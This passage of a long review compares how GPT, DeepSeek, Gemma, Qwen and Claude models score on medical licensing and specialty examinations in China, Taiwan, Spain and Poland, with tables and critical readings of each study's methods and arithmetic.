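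### GPT-3.5 fails fifteen papers

The five-year study *Performance of ChatGPT on Chinese national medical licensing examinations* tested GPT-3.5 on questions sent in Chinese through OpenAI's API. It excluded questions with figures, tables or chemical structures, and a clinician read each reply to determine which option the model had chosen.

| Year | Physicians | Pharmacists | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
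| 2017 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| 2018 | 54.7% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| 2019 | 51.3% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| 2020 | 51.2% | 48.0% | 46.1% |
| 2021 | 54.7% | 47.9% | 54.6% |

GPT-3.5 came closest on the 2017 nurse examination, where three more correct answers would have taken it over 60%. On the 2021 physician examination, it answered every item in clinical epidemiology, human parasitology and dermatology correctly, but fewer than half in pathology, pathophysiology, physiology, anatomy and public health regulations. It did about equally well on patient cases and plain knowledge items.

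They offer three explanations. The first is that OpenAI trained the model mostly on English text, with little Chinese. The second is that health law and policy differ between countries and change often, so a model trained mainly on English sources would get Chinese rules wrong. The third is that the model was poor at calculations such as drug doses, and that some items offer several reasonable options but accept only the best.

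The subject results give the second explanation only limited support. Public health regulations was a weak subject, but so were anatomy and physiology, which are the same in every country. The pharmacist results should be a better test because one whole paper covers drug regulation, but the study lists that paper as the third in its introduction and the fourth in its discussion. GPT-3.5 averaged 53 correct answers on the third paper and 62 on the fourth, its best result, so drug regulation was either a weak area or its strongest.

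### GPT-4 passes the 2022 physician examination

Fang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How does ChatGPT-4 preform on non-English national medical licensing examination?*, gave GPT-4 the 2022 physician examination in Chinese, which took place after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 answered 442 of 600 items correctly (73.7%), 82 more than the pass mark of 360. Its scores on the four units ranged from 70% to 76%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The 65 medical students in the comparison group averaged 412.7 points, with scores from 295 to 474.

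One item describes a 28-year-old diver who surfaced very fast after his breathing equipment failed. Three days later he has muscle spasms and joint pain, and examinees must identify the most likely cause, which is gas bubbles in the blood vessels. A student trained in any country could answer this, so a model that gets it wrong in Chinese but right in English has a language problem.

The team then removed the options from the 260 case items and asked GPT-4 to answer in its own words. Two physicians marked 47.7% of its answers correct. GPT-4's 73.7% score also covers 340 knowledge items that the team did not rewrite, so the difference between the two percentages does not measure the effect of removing the options. GPT-4's explanation supported its answer in 85% of the correct replies and 59.5% of the incorrect ones.

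Fang and colleagues also translated the case items into English and found almost no gain, with correct answers rising from 256 to 260. These counts are hard to believe because there were only 260 case items. GPT-4 would have answered nearly all of them correctly in Chinese but only 186 of the 340 knowledge items. The translation result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of language.

### Taiwan's two kinds of medicine

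Taiwan licenses doctors of traditional Chinese medicine through a separate examination. It covers ancient medical texts, herbal formulas, acupuncture and the traditional treatment of disease, and candidates need an average of 60 out of 100 to pass. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*, Tseng, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the 476 text-only items from the first examination of 2022. It answered 209 correctly (43.9%), which was below the pass mark but above the 25% expected from guessing. Two resident doctors of traditional medicine who took the same test without preparing scored 70.0% and 78.4%.

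The team also asked GPT-4 to explain every option, and used the explanations to classify its mistakes. Judged by these explanations, it got 290 items wrong. In 263 of them it lacked or misunderstood the relevant concept, in 20 it gave correct information that did not answer the question, and in seven it failed to understand the question. Conceptual errors made up 91% of the mistakes, though the paper reports them as 55.3% because it divides by all 476 items.

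Some of these mistakes came from words that have different meanings in traditional and Western medicine, which a model can get wrong even when it reads the rest of the sentence correctly. GPT-4 explained 肝 as the physical liver, although the traditional concept is not quite the same. It explained 瘧 as malaria, but in traditional medicine the term covers a wider group of similar illnesses, including some that the malaria parasite does not cause.

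GPT-4 did far better on Taiwan's ordinary medical licensing examination, which is also mostly in traditional Chinese characters. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing medical AI*, tested three models on 1,188 text-only items from its first stage, which covers basic subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. GPT-3.5 scored 65.7%, GPT-4 95.7% and GPT-4o 96.7%. Translating the questions into English barely changed GPT-4o's score (98.5%, against 98.1% in Chinese), though the Chinese score left almost no room for improvement.

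GPT-4 scored about 50 points higher on Western medicine than on traditional medicine, although both examinations were in Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because many of the ordinary items include English medical terms, while the traditional examination draws on texts in classical Chinese, which is harder to read than modern Chinese. GPT-4's training data may also have contained some of the ordinary papers. But Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 averaged 87.8% on the ordinary examination, and even that score leaves a gap of more than 40 points. Most of the gap probably comes from GPT-4's weaker knowledge of traditional medicine. Language may explain some of the rest, since translation and notes on Chinese terms were among the changes that took GPT-4 over the pass mark on Korea's traditional medicine examination.

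GPT-4o also did poorly on questions about traditional medicine. In *Large Language Model Evaluation in Traditional Chinese Medicine for Stroke*, it scored 52.6% on 137 multiple-choice items, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1%. The gap was widest on the principles and methods of treatment, where GPT-4o scored 40% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65%.

### DeepSeek and the later OpenAI models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model anyone can download, in January 2025. Two weeks later, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, tested it on the 2021 physician examination. R1 answered 573 of the 600 items correctly, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 answered 558. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 pro and o3-mini scored between 450 and 455, so the reasoning models o1 pro and o3-mini had no real advantage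 over GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 had scored 328 on the 2021 examination in the five-year study. Two other Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 3, scored 572 and 555.

R1 also declined to answer three obstetrics and gynaecology questions. The researchers excluded them and reported a score of 96.0%, but counting them as wrong would lower it only to 95.5%.

The 92% often quoted for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a different comparison, in which GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The review *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* gives both figures, and *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the examination as the 2024 one. R1's lead came mainly from the easy items, and it did about as well as GPT-4o on the hard ones.

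Liao and colleagues gave a later version of R1 all 19 physician examinations from 2004 to 2022. It averaged 91.2%, but its scores fell from 95.0% on the 2010 examination to 85.3% on the 2022 one. They suggest this is because examiners have put more weight on clinical judgment since reforms in 2014. Older examinations have also had more time to spread online and enter the training data, which could also explain the decline.

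On the 2021 examination, this later R1 scored 513, 60 points below the earlier version's score in the test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Liao and colleagues uploaded 150 items at a time, while the other team entered most items separately. The two teams also took their questions from different commercial sources, which may not match exactly. A 60-point gap is large enough that scores from different studies of nominally the same Chinese examination need careful comparison.

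One of R1's mistakes could have harmed a patient. In the question, a man taking methimazole for an overactive thyroid develops a dangerously low white blood cell count. The correct next step is radioactive iodine. R1 chose to switch him to propylthiouracil, with the explanation that it would not cause the same reaction again. V3 chose correctly, and its explanation included the fact that propylthiouracil carries a similar risk.

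Researchers have run similar comparisons on the other health examinations. *Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,306 pharmacist examination items from the same years as the five-year study. It reports a score of 76.1% for GPT-4o, but its yearly results add up to 1,654 correct answers, exactly 100 fewer than its stated total. The lower count gives 71.7%, which is still a pass.

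In March 2025, Xu, Cong and colleagues tested several models on 237 items from the 2024 nurse examination (*Performance of the Large Language Models*, 2025). Zhan and colleagues followed successive models on nurse practice questions from 2022 to 2025. Niu, Tang and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking, on 3,909 items from the examination for junior medical laboratory staff (*Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, 2026).

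| Examination | OpenAI model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, 2021 | GPT-4o: 75.3% | DeepSeek-R1: 96.0% |
| Physicians, 2024 | GPT-4o: 87.2% | DeepSeek-R1: 92.0% |
| Pharmacists, 2017–2021 | GPT-4o: 71.7% | DeepSeek-R1: 90.0% |
| Nurses, 2024 | GPT-4o: 67.9% | DeepSeek-V3: 88.2% |
| Nurses, 2025 practice items | GPT-4o: 75.0% | Qwen2.5: 78.8% |
| Laboratory staff, 2015–2024 | ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking: 88.7% | DeepSeek-R1: 92.0% |

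(The 2024 nurse figures are from the first of two attempts, and the laboratory figures are from the first of three. The laboratory study gives its total as 3,879 items, but its four papers add up to 3,909.)

The Chinese model scores higher in every row, by 3 to 21 points. ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking trails by only about three points, although an easier examination may partly explain the small gap.

### Was there too little Chinese text?

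The best evidence for this explanation is a translation test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o's score on the 2021 physician examination rose from 452 to 501 when they gave it the questions in English. The medicine was the same, so the 49-point difference must be due to language, which accounts for about 40% of GPT-4o's 121-point deficit against R1. The other 72 points remained in English, so GPT-4o also seems to have had less of the knowledge the examination tests.

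The researchers think R1 had learned more of the right material. Its visible reasoning often referred to textbooks from the People's Medical Publishing House, which the examination board treats as the final authority on disputed questions. They also point out that 51 of the 600 items concerned tuberculosis, which is about 13 times as common in China as in the United States, so there is probably more Chinese writing about it. A shortage of Chinese text therefore affects a model's medical knowledge as well as its reading.

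The researchers estimate that Chinese makes up under 5% of OpenAI's training data and over 40% of DeepSeek's, but they cite no source, and neither company has published the actual figures.

Local law explains less of the models' difficulty than the five-year study suggested. In *Performance of ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the health law related questions*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that o1 scored 79.5% and DeepSeek-R1 93.5% on 400 health-law questions from the physician examination's official guidebook. OpenAI's model was clearly behind, but by less than o1 pro was on the full 2021 examination. In the pharmacist study, GPT-4o scored about 73% on law and ethics but only 60% on basic pharmaceutical science. On the 2025 nurse practice items, it scored 83.3% on ethics and regulations and 63.2% on psychiatric nursing. OpenAI's models make mistakes about Chinese law, but by 2025 it was no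 longer their weakest subject.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro nearly matched the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on the 2024 nurse examination. Gemini scored 84.0% and 86.5% in two attempts, against 88.2% and 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o scored 67.9% and 70.0%. So a model does not have to come from a Chinese company to do well in Chinese. However, Google may have used more Chinese text than OpenAI did, in which case Gemini's result would fit the explanation that training on more Chinese text improves scores. The strongest evidence against that explanation would be a model trained mainly on English matching the Chinese models on the same examination in Chinese.

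## Spain's examination for entry to specialty training

Spain's MIR ranks candidates for training posts, whereas the Japanese, Chinese and Taiwanese examinations test whether a candidate reaches a pass mark. The MIR also deducts points for wrong answers, so candidates and models can in principle score higher by leaving blank the questions they would get wrong.

### Points, ranks and posts

Candidates have four and a half hours to answer the 200 questions and 10 reserve questions. A commission of seven approves the paper and the answer key. After the examination it considers objections, annuls faulty questions and replaces them with reserve questions. The health ministry's order for the January 2027 examination, *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (Ministerio de Sanidad, 2026), keeps these commissions and offers 9,676 training posts in medicine. Papers are labelled with the year of the official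 call, so candidates sat the 2024 paper in January 2025.

A blank earns nothing. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being right, the expected gain from answering, with three points for a right answer and one lost for a wrong one, is

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

Answering a question gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. A blind guess among four options has exactly that chance, so it breaks even on average. A candidate who can rule out one option and guesses among the other three gains a third of a point on average, and one who can rule out two gains a full point. Even an unsure candidate should therefore usually answer.

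Published results use the net score, which is the points divided by three, or the number of right answers minus a third of the wrong ones. Someone with 150 right and 50 wrong answers has a net score of 133.3.

Candidates choose a specialty and a hospital in order of rank. A specialty's cut-off is the rank of the person who takes its last post. Family medicine has the most posts, and in 2026 the last of its 2,544 went to the candidate ranked 14,924, according to semFYC (2026), the Spanish society for that specialty. Spain offered 9,276 medical posts that year, so more than 5,000 people with better ranks had not taken a post. Candidates with mediocre ranks can therefore still get a post, and a good rank mainly gives them a wider choice.

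### Scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

In August 2023, Guillen-Grima and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 182 usable text-only questions from the 2022 exam, in blocks of ten (*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT*, 2023). GPT-3.5 answered 63.2% correctly and GPT-4 86.8%. Translating the questions into English raised the scores by 3.3 and 1.1 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. An earlier Spanish team had measured 54.8% for GPT-3.5 on the same exam. Guillen-Grima and colleagues suspect they got a higher score because their prompt told the model which exam the questions came from.

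The researchers also rated how much harm each of GPT-4's 24 wrong answers would have done if a doctor had acted on it, using a scale designed for medication errors. Ten were in the mildest category and none were in the two most severe. But the mistakes were not trivial. For example, GPT-4 chose lithium for a pregnant woman with bipolar disorder, where the answer key had olanzapine.

Benito and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and o1 on the 2024 exam, which was newer than GPT-4o's training data. They pasted each question into a new chat without instructions. On the 176 text-only questions, GPT-4o got 158 right and o1 got 163. The instructors at the exam-preparation company Academia AMIR got 166, and candidates who had uploaded their answers to its website averaged 100. The differences between the two models and the instructors were not statistically significant.

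The instructors are a demanding comparison. At least two per specialty worked on the exam, and the group settled its answers by discussion within the candidates' time limit. They could consult textbooks and language models. Benito and colleagues report that the instructors used the models rarely, and only for ambiguous questions, but the 94.3% is still not a purely human score.

Questions that were hard for people were, to some extent, also hard for both models. The models answered all 32 of the easiest questions correctly, but of the 13 hardest, GPT-4o got only eight and o1 got 10, while the instructors got nine. GPT-4o also did worse on questions that required choosing the wrong statement or the step to avoid, scoring 78% on these 36 questions and 94% on the rest. The instructors scored 94% on both. o1's drop was smaller, from 94% to 89%, and not significant.

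A year later, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, tested GPT-5.2 and several competing models on the January 2026 exam two days after the ministry released it. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 answered 199 of the 200 questions correctly, including all 24 with images. A group of 51 AMIR instructors, this time without books or AI, scored 194, and the average candidate scored 131.

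| Paper | Model | Text-only questions right | Average candidate | Instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | – | – |
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 86.8% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 56.6% | 94.3% |
| 2024 | o1 | 92.6% | 56.6% | 94.3% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, high effort | 99.4% | 66.1% | 96.6% |

Part of the last jump probably came from easier questions, since the average candidate scored almost ten points higher in January 2026 than a year earlier. Both averages come from candidates who chose to upload their answers and who may not be typical.

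### Where a model would stand in the ranking

Unlike these studies, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) turned scores into ranks, for four open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers chose models small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card, for hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company. Two were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The others were Google's Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma with extra medical training.

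The team collected 2,595 questions from the twelve exam papers of 2014 to 2025, but scored only the 1,552 from 2018 onwards because their answer key for 2017 looked unreliable. They gave each model the questions in Spanish and required an option number as the answer. Thinking mode was off for the Qwen models.

The ministry no longer publishes individual results, but the trade press publishes the average net score and average rank of the doctors who entered each specialty and, for the 2023 exam, the scores and ranks of the last doctors admitted. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues joined these points into a curve and used it to estimate each model's rank.

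| Model | Accuracy, 2018–2024 papers | Accuracy, January 2026 paper | Estimated rank, 2023 paper | Estimated rank, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 76.8% | 1,628 | 626 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 78.9% | 2,284 | 719 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 77.8% | 3,029 | 1,387 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 65.5% | 6,212 | 4,843 |

With Gemma's result on the 2023 paper, a doctor could still have chosen among 43 of 45 specialties. Qwen3-8B's would have left 22.

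The ranks are approximate because they assume a typical academic record, and a different draw of 196 questions could have put Gemma anywhere from about 560th to 3,690th in 2023. The curve for 2024 is based only on averages and gives a much better rank for the same score, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues call those placements optimistic.

Even so, the curve gives an estimate of GPT-4o's rank on the 2024 exam. GPT-4o got 158 of the text-only questions right and 18 wrong. If it had also got all 24 image questions wrong, its net score would have been 158 − 42/3 = 144, compared with Gemma's 130.7. On the same optimistic curve, a score of 144 would rank better than 626th among the 13,711 people who sat the exam.

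### Why leaving blanks never helped

The team recorded the probability that each model gave to each option number and took the highest as its confidence. They then looked for questions that a model should have left blank. For each exam paper, they sorted the model's answers to the other seven papers into ten groups by confidence and measured each group's accuracy, so that they didn't judge a paper by its own answers. The rule was to leave a question blank if the model's answer fell into a group that was right less than 25% of the time.

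Under the rule, no model left a question blank on any paper. Even among the tenth of its answers in which it was least confident, a model was right 29% to 47% of the time. The three larger models were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. But the models were badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% to 99% and an accuracy of 62% to 76%.

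The MIR's penalty is too small to distinguish a model that recognises its weak answers from one that does not. If a right answer earns *a* points and a wrong one costs *b* points, a candidate gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). If a wrong answer lost two points instead of one, the threshold would be 40%, and three of the four models would have scored higher by skipping the tenth of questions on which they were least confident. In a clinic, a wrong answer can do far more harm than an admission of ignorance, so a model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right matters much more there than in this examination.

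MedGemma, the medically trained version of Gemma, was less overconfident than the original, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It was also 2.3 points less accurate over all the papers.

All four models scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on the January 2026 exam, which candidates sat after the models' release, than on the older exams. This gives no sign that the models had memorised answers, but the new exam was probably easier than the one before it, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues caution against relying on a single new exam.

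They also examined the models' reasons for their right answers, using 108 questions for which physicians had published comments on the wrong options. The models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and a larger language model compared these reasons with the physicians', without a physician checking its judgments. Between 13% (Gemma) and 38% (Qwen3-8B) of the right answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one option. In a question about a former smoker with newly clubbed fingers, for example, MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer but dismissed pulmonary fibrosis as not usually linked to clubbing, although fibrosis is a classic cause. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the judging model marked some sound reasons as wrong when the option contained a negative.

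These are small models that answered directly, and the results may not carry over to GPT-5.2.

### Are the models simply stronger candidates?

García-Hidalgo and colleagues asked whether language models and people find the same questions difficult, which accuracy alone cannot show. A very good human candidate gets the easy questions right and most of the hard ones too. If a language model were simply a stronger candidate of the same kind, it should lose its few points on the questions that people find hardest.

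The study used the January 2026 exams in medicine (203 questions), nursing (220), psychology (210) and pharmacy (206), 839 valid questions in all. All four have the MIR's format and penalty for wrong answers. The study tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each of these six answered every question once with no added instruction and once with an instruction to act as an expert, making twelve configurations. The expert instruction changed each model's accuracy by less than one point.

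GPT-5.2 at high effort, without the instruction, did best, with 795 correct answers (94.8%). It scored 99.5% in medicine, 97.1% in pharmacy, 92.4% in psychology and 90.5% in nursing. Claude Haiku did worst, at 85.2%. The average candidate scored between 56% and 65% in the three professions with published figures.

Item facility is the share of test takers who answer a question correctly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated it for people from candidates' answers, leaving out blanks because the models never left any. For the models, it was the share of the twelve configurations that answered correctly. Both figures were available for 828 questions. The team then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between them, which is 1 if the questions fall in exactly the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

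Questions that were hard for people were also, to some extent, hard for the models. The correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45), ranging from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology. The configurations were right 72% of the time on the tenth of questions that people found hardest, and always right on the easiest tenth.

A correlation of 0.40 could be misleadingly low, because all twelve configurations were right on 668 of the 828 questions. Those questions tie for first place, and ties hide any agreement about their order. To find out how much this mattered, the team simulated models that were exactly what the "stronger candidate" idea implies. Each question had a single difficulty, taken from the human results, and every model had the same advantage over people on every question. In symbols, if a share *h* of people answer correctly, a model's chance *m* satisfies

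log[*m*/(1 − *m*)] = log[*h*/(1 − *h*)] + Δ,

where Δ is the advantage, set so that the simulated models were as accurate on average as the real ones. The formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. If the constant were 20, a question that 50% of people got right would have a 95% chance of a right answer from the model, and one that 20% got right would have an 83% chance.

With ties included, the simulated correlation averaged 0.63. It fell between 0.59 and 0.66 in 95% of the 2,000 simulations and was never as low as 0.40. On 147 questions, fewer than half of the people were right but all twelve configurations were, whereas the simulation predicted about 51 such questions. Versions of the simulation that allowed for lucky guesses or used a different Δ led to the same conclusion.

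There were no questions of the opposite kind, which at least 80% of people got right and most configurations got wrong. The simulation produced the same asymmetry, so it follows from the models' high scores and is not evidence of a difference in kind.

The simplest version of the "stronger candidate" idea therefore fails. One plausible reason is that people often miss a question because it concerns a rare fact, and rarity is less of an obstacle for a program trained on far more text than anyone could read. The result does not show this, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues say they have ruled out only one specific model of shared difficulty. The twelve configurations also come from only four language models. Because related models tend to make the same mistakes, the twelve give less information about a question than independent test takers would, and this alone could lower the correlation.

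### Tempting options and long options

The team next tested whether models choose the same wrong answers as people, using 147 "trap" questions on which the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. (This is a different set from the 147 questions above, and the two share only 77.) People answered 24% of the trap questions correctly, and the models answered 80% correctly. The models got 96% of the other questions right, so they also did worse on the trap questions, but still far better than people did.

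When a configuration chose a wrong option, it picked the wrong option most popular among people 63.7% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%, but that is a poor baseline for judging whether models share human misconceptions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the models had spread their mistakes over the wrong options in the same proportions as people did, they would have picked the most popular one 64.9% of the time. The difference of about one point is well within the margin of error, so the models erred in much the same way as people. The test cannot show whether they shared a misconception or whether the option was just the most plausible of the three. The team also devised the 64.9% comparison after seeing the data, which makes it less persuasive than a test planned in advance.

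A model might also pass by using clues in how the questions are written. Examiners often make the correct option longer, because it needs qualifications to be strictly true. García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple statistical program with no medical knowledge on eleven surface features of the options, such as length, position, words like "always" and overlap with the question's wording. They trained it on three examinations at a time and tested it on the fourth.

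The program chose the right option 34.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Nearly all of this advantage came from the length of the options, since always choosing the longest one gave 34.6%. In medicine, the longest option was correct 39.4% of the time. Under the MIR's scoring, a candidate who knew nothing and always chose the longest option would have earned a net score of about 39 out of 203.

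The language models' scores do not seem to come from the eleven features that the program used. The models were right on 93.2% of the questions that the program solved and 91.7% of the others, but the questions that it solved were also easier for people. After adjustment for that difference, the models' odds of being right were, if anything, slightly lower on the questions that the program solved (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.72 to 1.04). This rules out heavy reliance on these features, but it does not show whether the models used subtler cues or had seen similar questions in training.

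### Do the images matter?

García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave the models the images in the medicine examination, and the models scored 89.9% on image questions and 96.6% on the rest. In nursing and pharmacy, the models received only the text and scored 71.2% on image questions and 95.1% on the rest. The examinations also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of providing the images.

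Carpio Salmerón and colleagues provide a better comparison because they gave the models the 24 image questions of the January 2026 medical exam paper both with and without the images. They do not list the results without images, but subtracting the text-only scores from their totals gives those results. Each model answered the 24 questions under two prompts, so the maximum is 48.

| Model | Right with the image | Right without it |
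|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 48 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 47 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 42 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 39 |
| All six | 259 of 288 | 258 of 288 |

(For one of the Claude Opus runs, the printed score on image questions is two lower than the printed total implies. The table uses the total, which also fits the 89.9% that García-Hidalgo and colleagues report.)

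Overall, the models did as well without the images as with them. The images may have helped GPT-5.2 a little at higher effort and lowered Haiku's score, though differences of four to six answers are small. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues write that accuracy generally fell without the images, above all in smaller models, but their totals show Haiku doing better without them. Their instructors also answered all 24 questions correctly without the images. Most of these questions can evidently be solved from the text alone.

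Earlier studies also found that images made little difference to scores. On the 2022 exam, GPT-4 got three of 23 image questions right in Spanish and six in English, about what guessing would give, and the images made no significant difference. The open models answered 171 image questions from the 2019 to 2025 exams under three conditions. Gemma scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. Swapping or removing the image changed 13% to 20% of the two Google models' answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

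Some questions in other professions may be unanswerable without their images. The correlation left out eleven of the 839 questions, and GPT-5.2 at high effort got only one of those right, when guessing should have produced two or three. Ten of the eleven were nursing questions with images that the models never received, which helps to explain why nursing was GPT-5.2's weakest paper. Without the eleven, its overall score rises from 94.8% to 95.9%.

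### The limits of the four-profession study

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also had Claude models classify 253 wrong answers, based on the explanations given with them. Claude Opus attributed 39% to gaps in knowledge, 27% to faulty reasoning and none to misunderstanding Spanish. The lack of errors attributed to Spanish suggests that language was no longer a main obstacle for these models, though the classification could have missed subtler effects. Claude Opus marked 6.3% of the mistakes as potentially dangerous and Claude Sonnet marked 11.7%, but the two often disagreed about which ones. No clinician checked the labels, and most of the mistakes were Claude's own, so García-Hidalgo and colleagues do not treat either figure as a measure of risk.

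The researchers acknowledge other limits. The results come from one year, one country, one examination format and a single run of each configuration. The researchers did not test whether similar questions were in the models' training data. They had only totals for each question, not individual candidates' answers, so they could not run the standard statistical tests of whether a question works the same way for two groups. They called all the analyses exploratory. Healthcademia, an education company, funded the work and runs a chatbot that the researchers also tested. They kept it out of the main comparison, and it scored 80.4%, below all twelve configurations.

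Their conclusion applies only to the models. A question that every model answers correctly may still separate strong candidates from weak ones. They did not measure whether such questions do, or how the models perform with patients.

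## Poland's specialist examinations, from 297 papers to one closely read study in orthopaedics

Doctors in Poland take the PES when they have finished or nearly finished specialty training, whereas Spain's MIR decides who may begin it. Each specialty has its own PES paper, so researchers can test a model on dozens of specialties in one format with one pass mark. This shows where the model's knowledge is weak better than a general licensing examination can.

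### Two marks, 60% and 75%

The Centre for Medical Examinations in Łódź (Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych, CEM) holds PES sessions in spring and autumn. To pass the written test, candidates must answer at least 72 of the 120 five-option questions (60%) correctly. The form of the oral examination varies by specialty.

Specialty training takes several years under a supervising specialist. Doctors complete a basic module, which related specialties may share, and then a specialist module, though some specialties have a single module. Doctors may sit the PES in their last year of training, so some pass it long before they receive the specialist title, according to the Polish health ministry's impact assessment for a planned change in the law (Ministerstwo Zdrowia, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2026).

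Under an act of November 2022, candidates who answer at least 90 items correctly (75%) skip the oral, and almost half of the candidates in a session do. The doctors' chamber had asked for this exemption. Its national office, Naczelna Izba Lekarska, found that only two of the 426 candidates with the top written grade over nine sessions had failed the oral. The national consultants, who advise the government on each specialty, think the oral tests different skills, and the ministry wants to make it compulsory again. *Largest changes to physician training in years* (Medexpress, 2026) reported in June that the draft had gone to public consultation.

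Doctors who score 65% and 80% on the written test both pass, but only the one with 65% must take the oral. This matters because the orthopaedics study discussed below uses 75% as its benchmark for a pass.

### 297 papers in 57 specialties

Pokrywka and colleagues sent each item to three OpenAI models in a separate call and asked for a one-letter answer in Polish. GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297 papers. The older GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0613, passed 184 (62%), and the newer one, gpt-4-0125-preview, passed 222 (75%). Answering with one letter kept the models from writing out their reasoning first, which may have lowered GPT-4's scores.

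The table shows seven papers from one session, spring 2018.

| Specialty | GPT-3.5 | Older GPT-4 | Newer GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 53.3% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| Internal medicine | 40.8% | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| Neurology | 41.7% | 66.7% | 74.2% |
| Orthopaedics | 28.3% | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| Occupational medicine | 40.0% | 58.3% | 56.7% |
| Conservative dentistry | 29.2% | 46.7% | 44.2% |
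| Orthodontics | 24.2% | 39.2% | 34.2% |

GPT-3.5's scores varied widely. It scored barely above chance in orthodontics but reached 56.7% on the spring 2019 paper in child and adolescent psychiatry, four questions short of a pass.

The older GPT-4 version failed every paper in eight of the specialties with at least four papers. Five were dental specialties, namely orthodontics, conservative dentistry, paediatric dentistry, dental surgery and prosthodontics (crowns, bridges and dentures). The others were maxillofacial surgery, occupational medicine, and balneology and physical medicine, a field that includes treatment with mineral baths. The newer version passed at least one paper in 52 of the 57 specialties. The exceptions were balneology, maxillofacial surgery, orthodontics, conservative dentistry and paediatric dentistry.

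Both GPT-4 versions passed every paper in internal medicine, geriatrics and adult psychiatry. In the table, the newer version scored between five and eight points higher than the older one in internal medicine, neurology and orthopaedics, but lower in the other four specialties.

### A radiology paper on which every model scored below chance

On the autumn 2020 radiology paper, GPT-3.5 answered 17 of the 120 items correctly, the older GPT-4 version 22 and the newer one 19. Random guessing would give 24 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so all three scores are in the range that guessing would produce. The newer GPT-4 version had scored between 65% and 74% on the four radiology papers from autumn 2018 to spring 2020, and the exam cannot have become that much harder in half a year.

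The most likely explanation is a fault in the data. The chamber published the questions and answer keys in separate PDF files, and a program had to match them by number. If the numbering slipped by one, or the key belonged to a different paper, even perfect answers would match the key only about a fifth of the time. Badly extracted text could also lower a score, but it would have to ruin nearly every question to bring GPT-4 down to chance.

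Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*, describe how such faults can arise in the same archive. One PDF can list its answer options across the page, down the page or in a table, and some keys print an X for items the examiners annulled.

Pokrywka and colleagues do not comment on the radiology result and count it as a fail for every model. Leaving it out would barely change the totals, which would be 184 and 222 passes out of 296. A smaller fault on another paper, such as an answer key that becomes misaligned halfway through, would be more worrying because it would lower a model's score by perhaps 20 points and look like an ordinary weak result.

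### Why the models struggled with dentistry

Pokrywka and colleagues presume that results differ between specialties because OpenAI's models saw much more text on some fields than on others, and that the results do not show how difficult a field is. Family medicine is broad but general, and both textbooks and popular websites discuss it, while dental specialties demand narrow, precise detail. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4 gives old and new guidelines equal weight, which would lower its scores in fields where treatment changes fast. They did not test any of these ideas.

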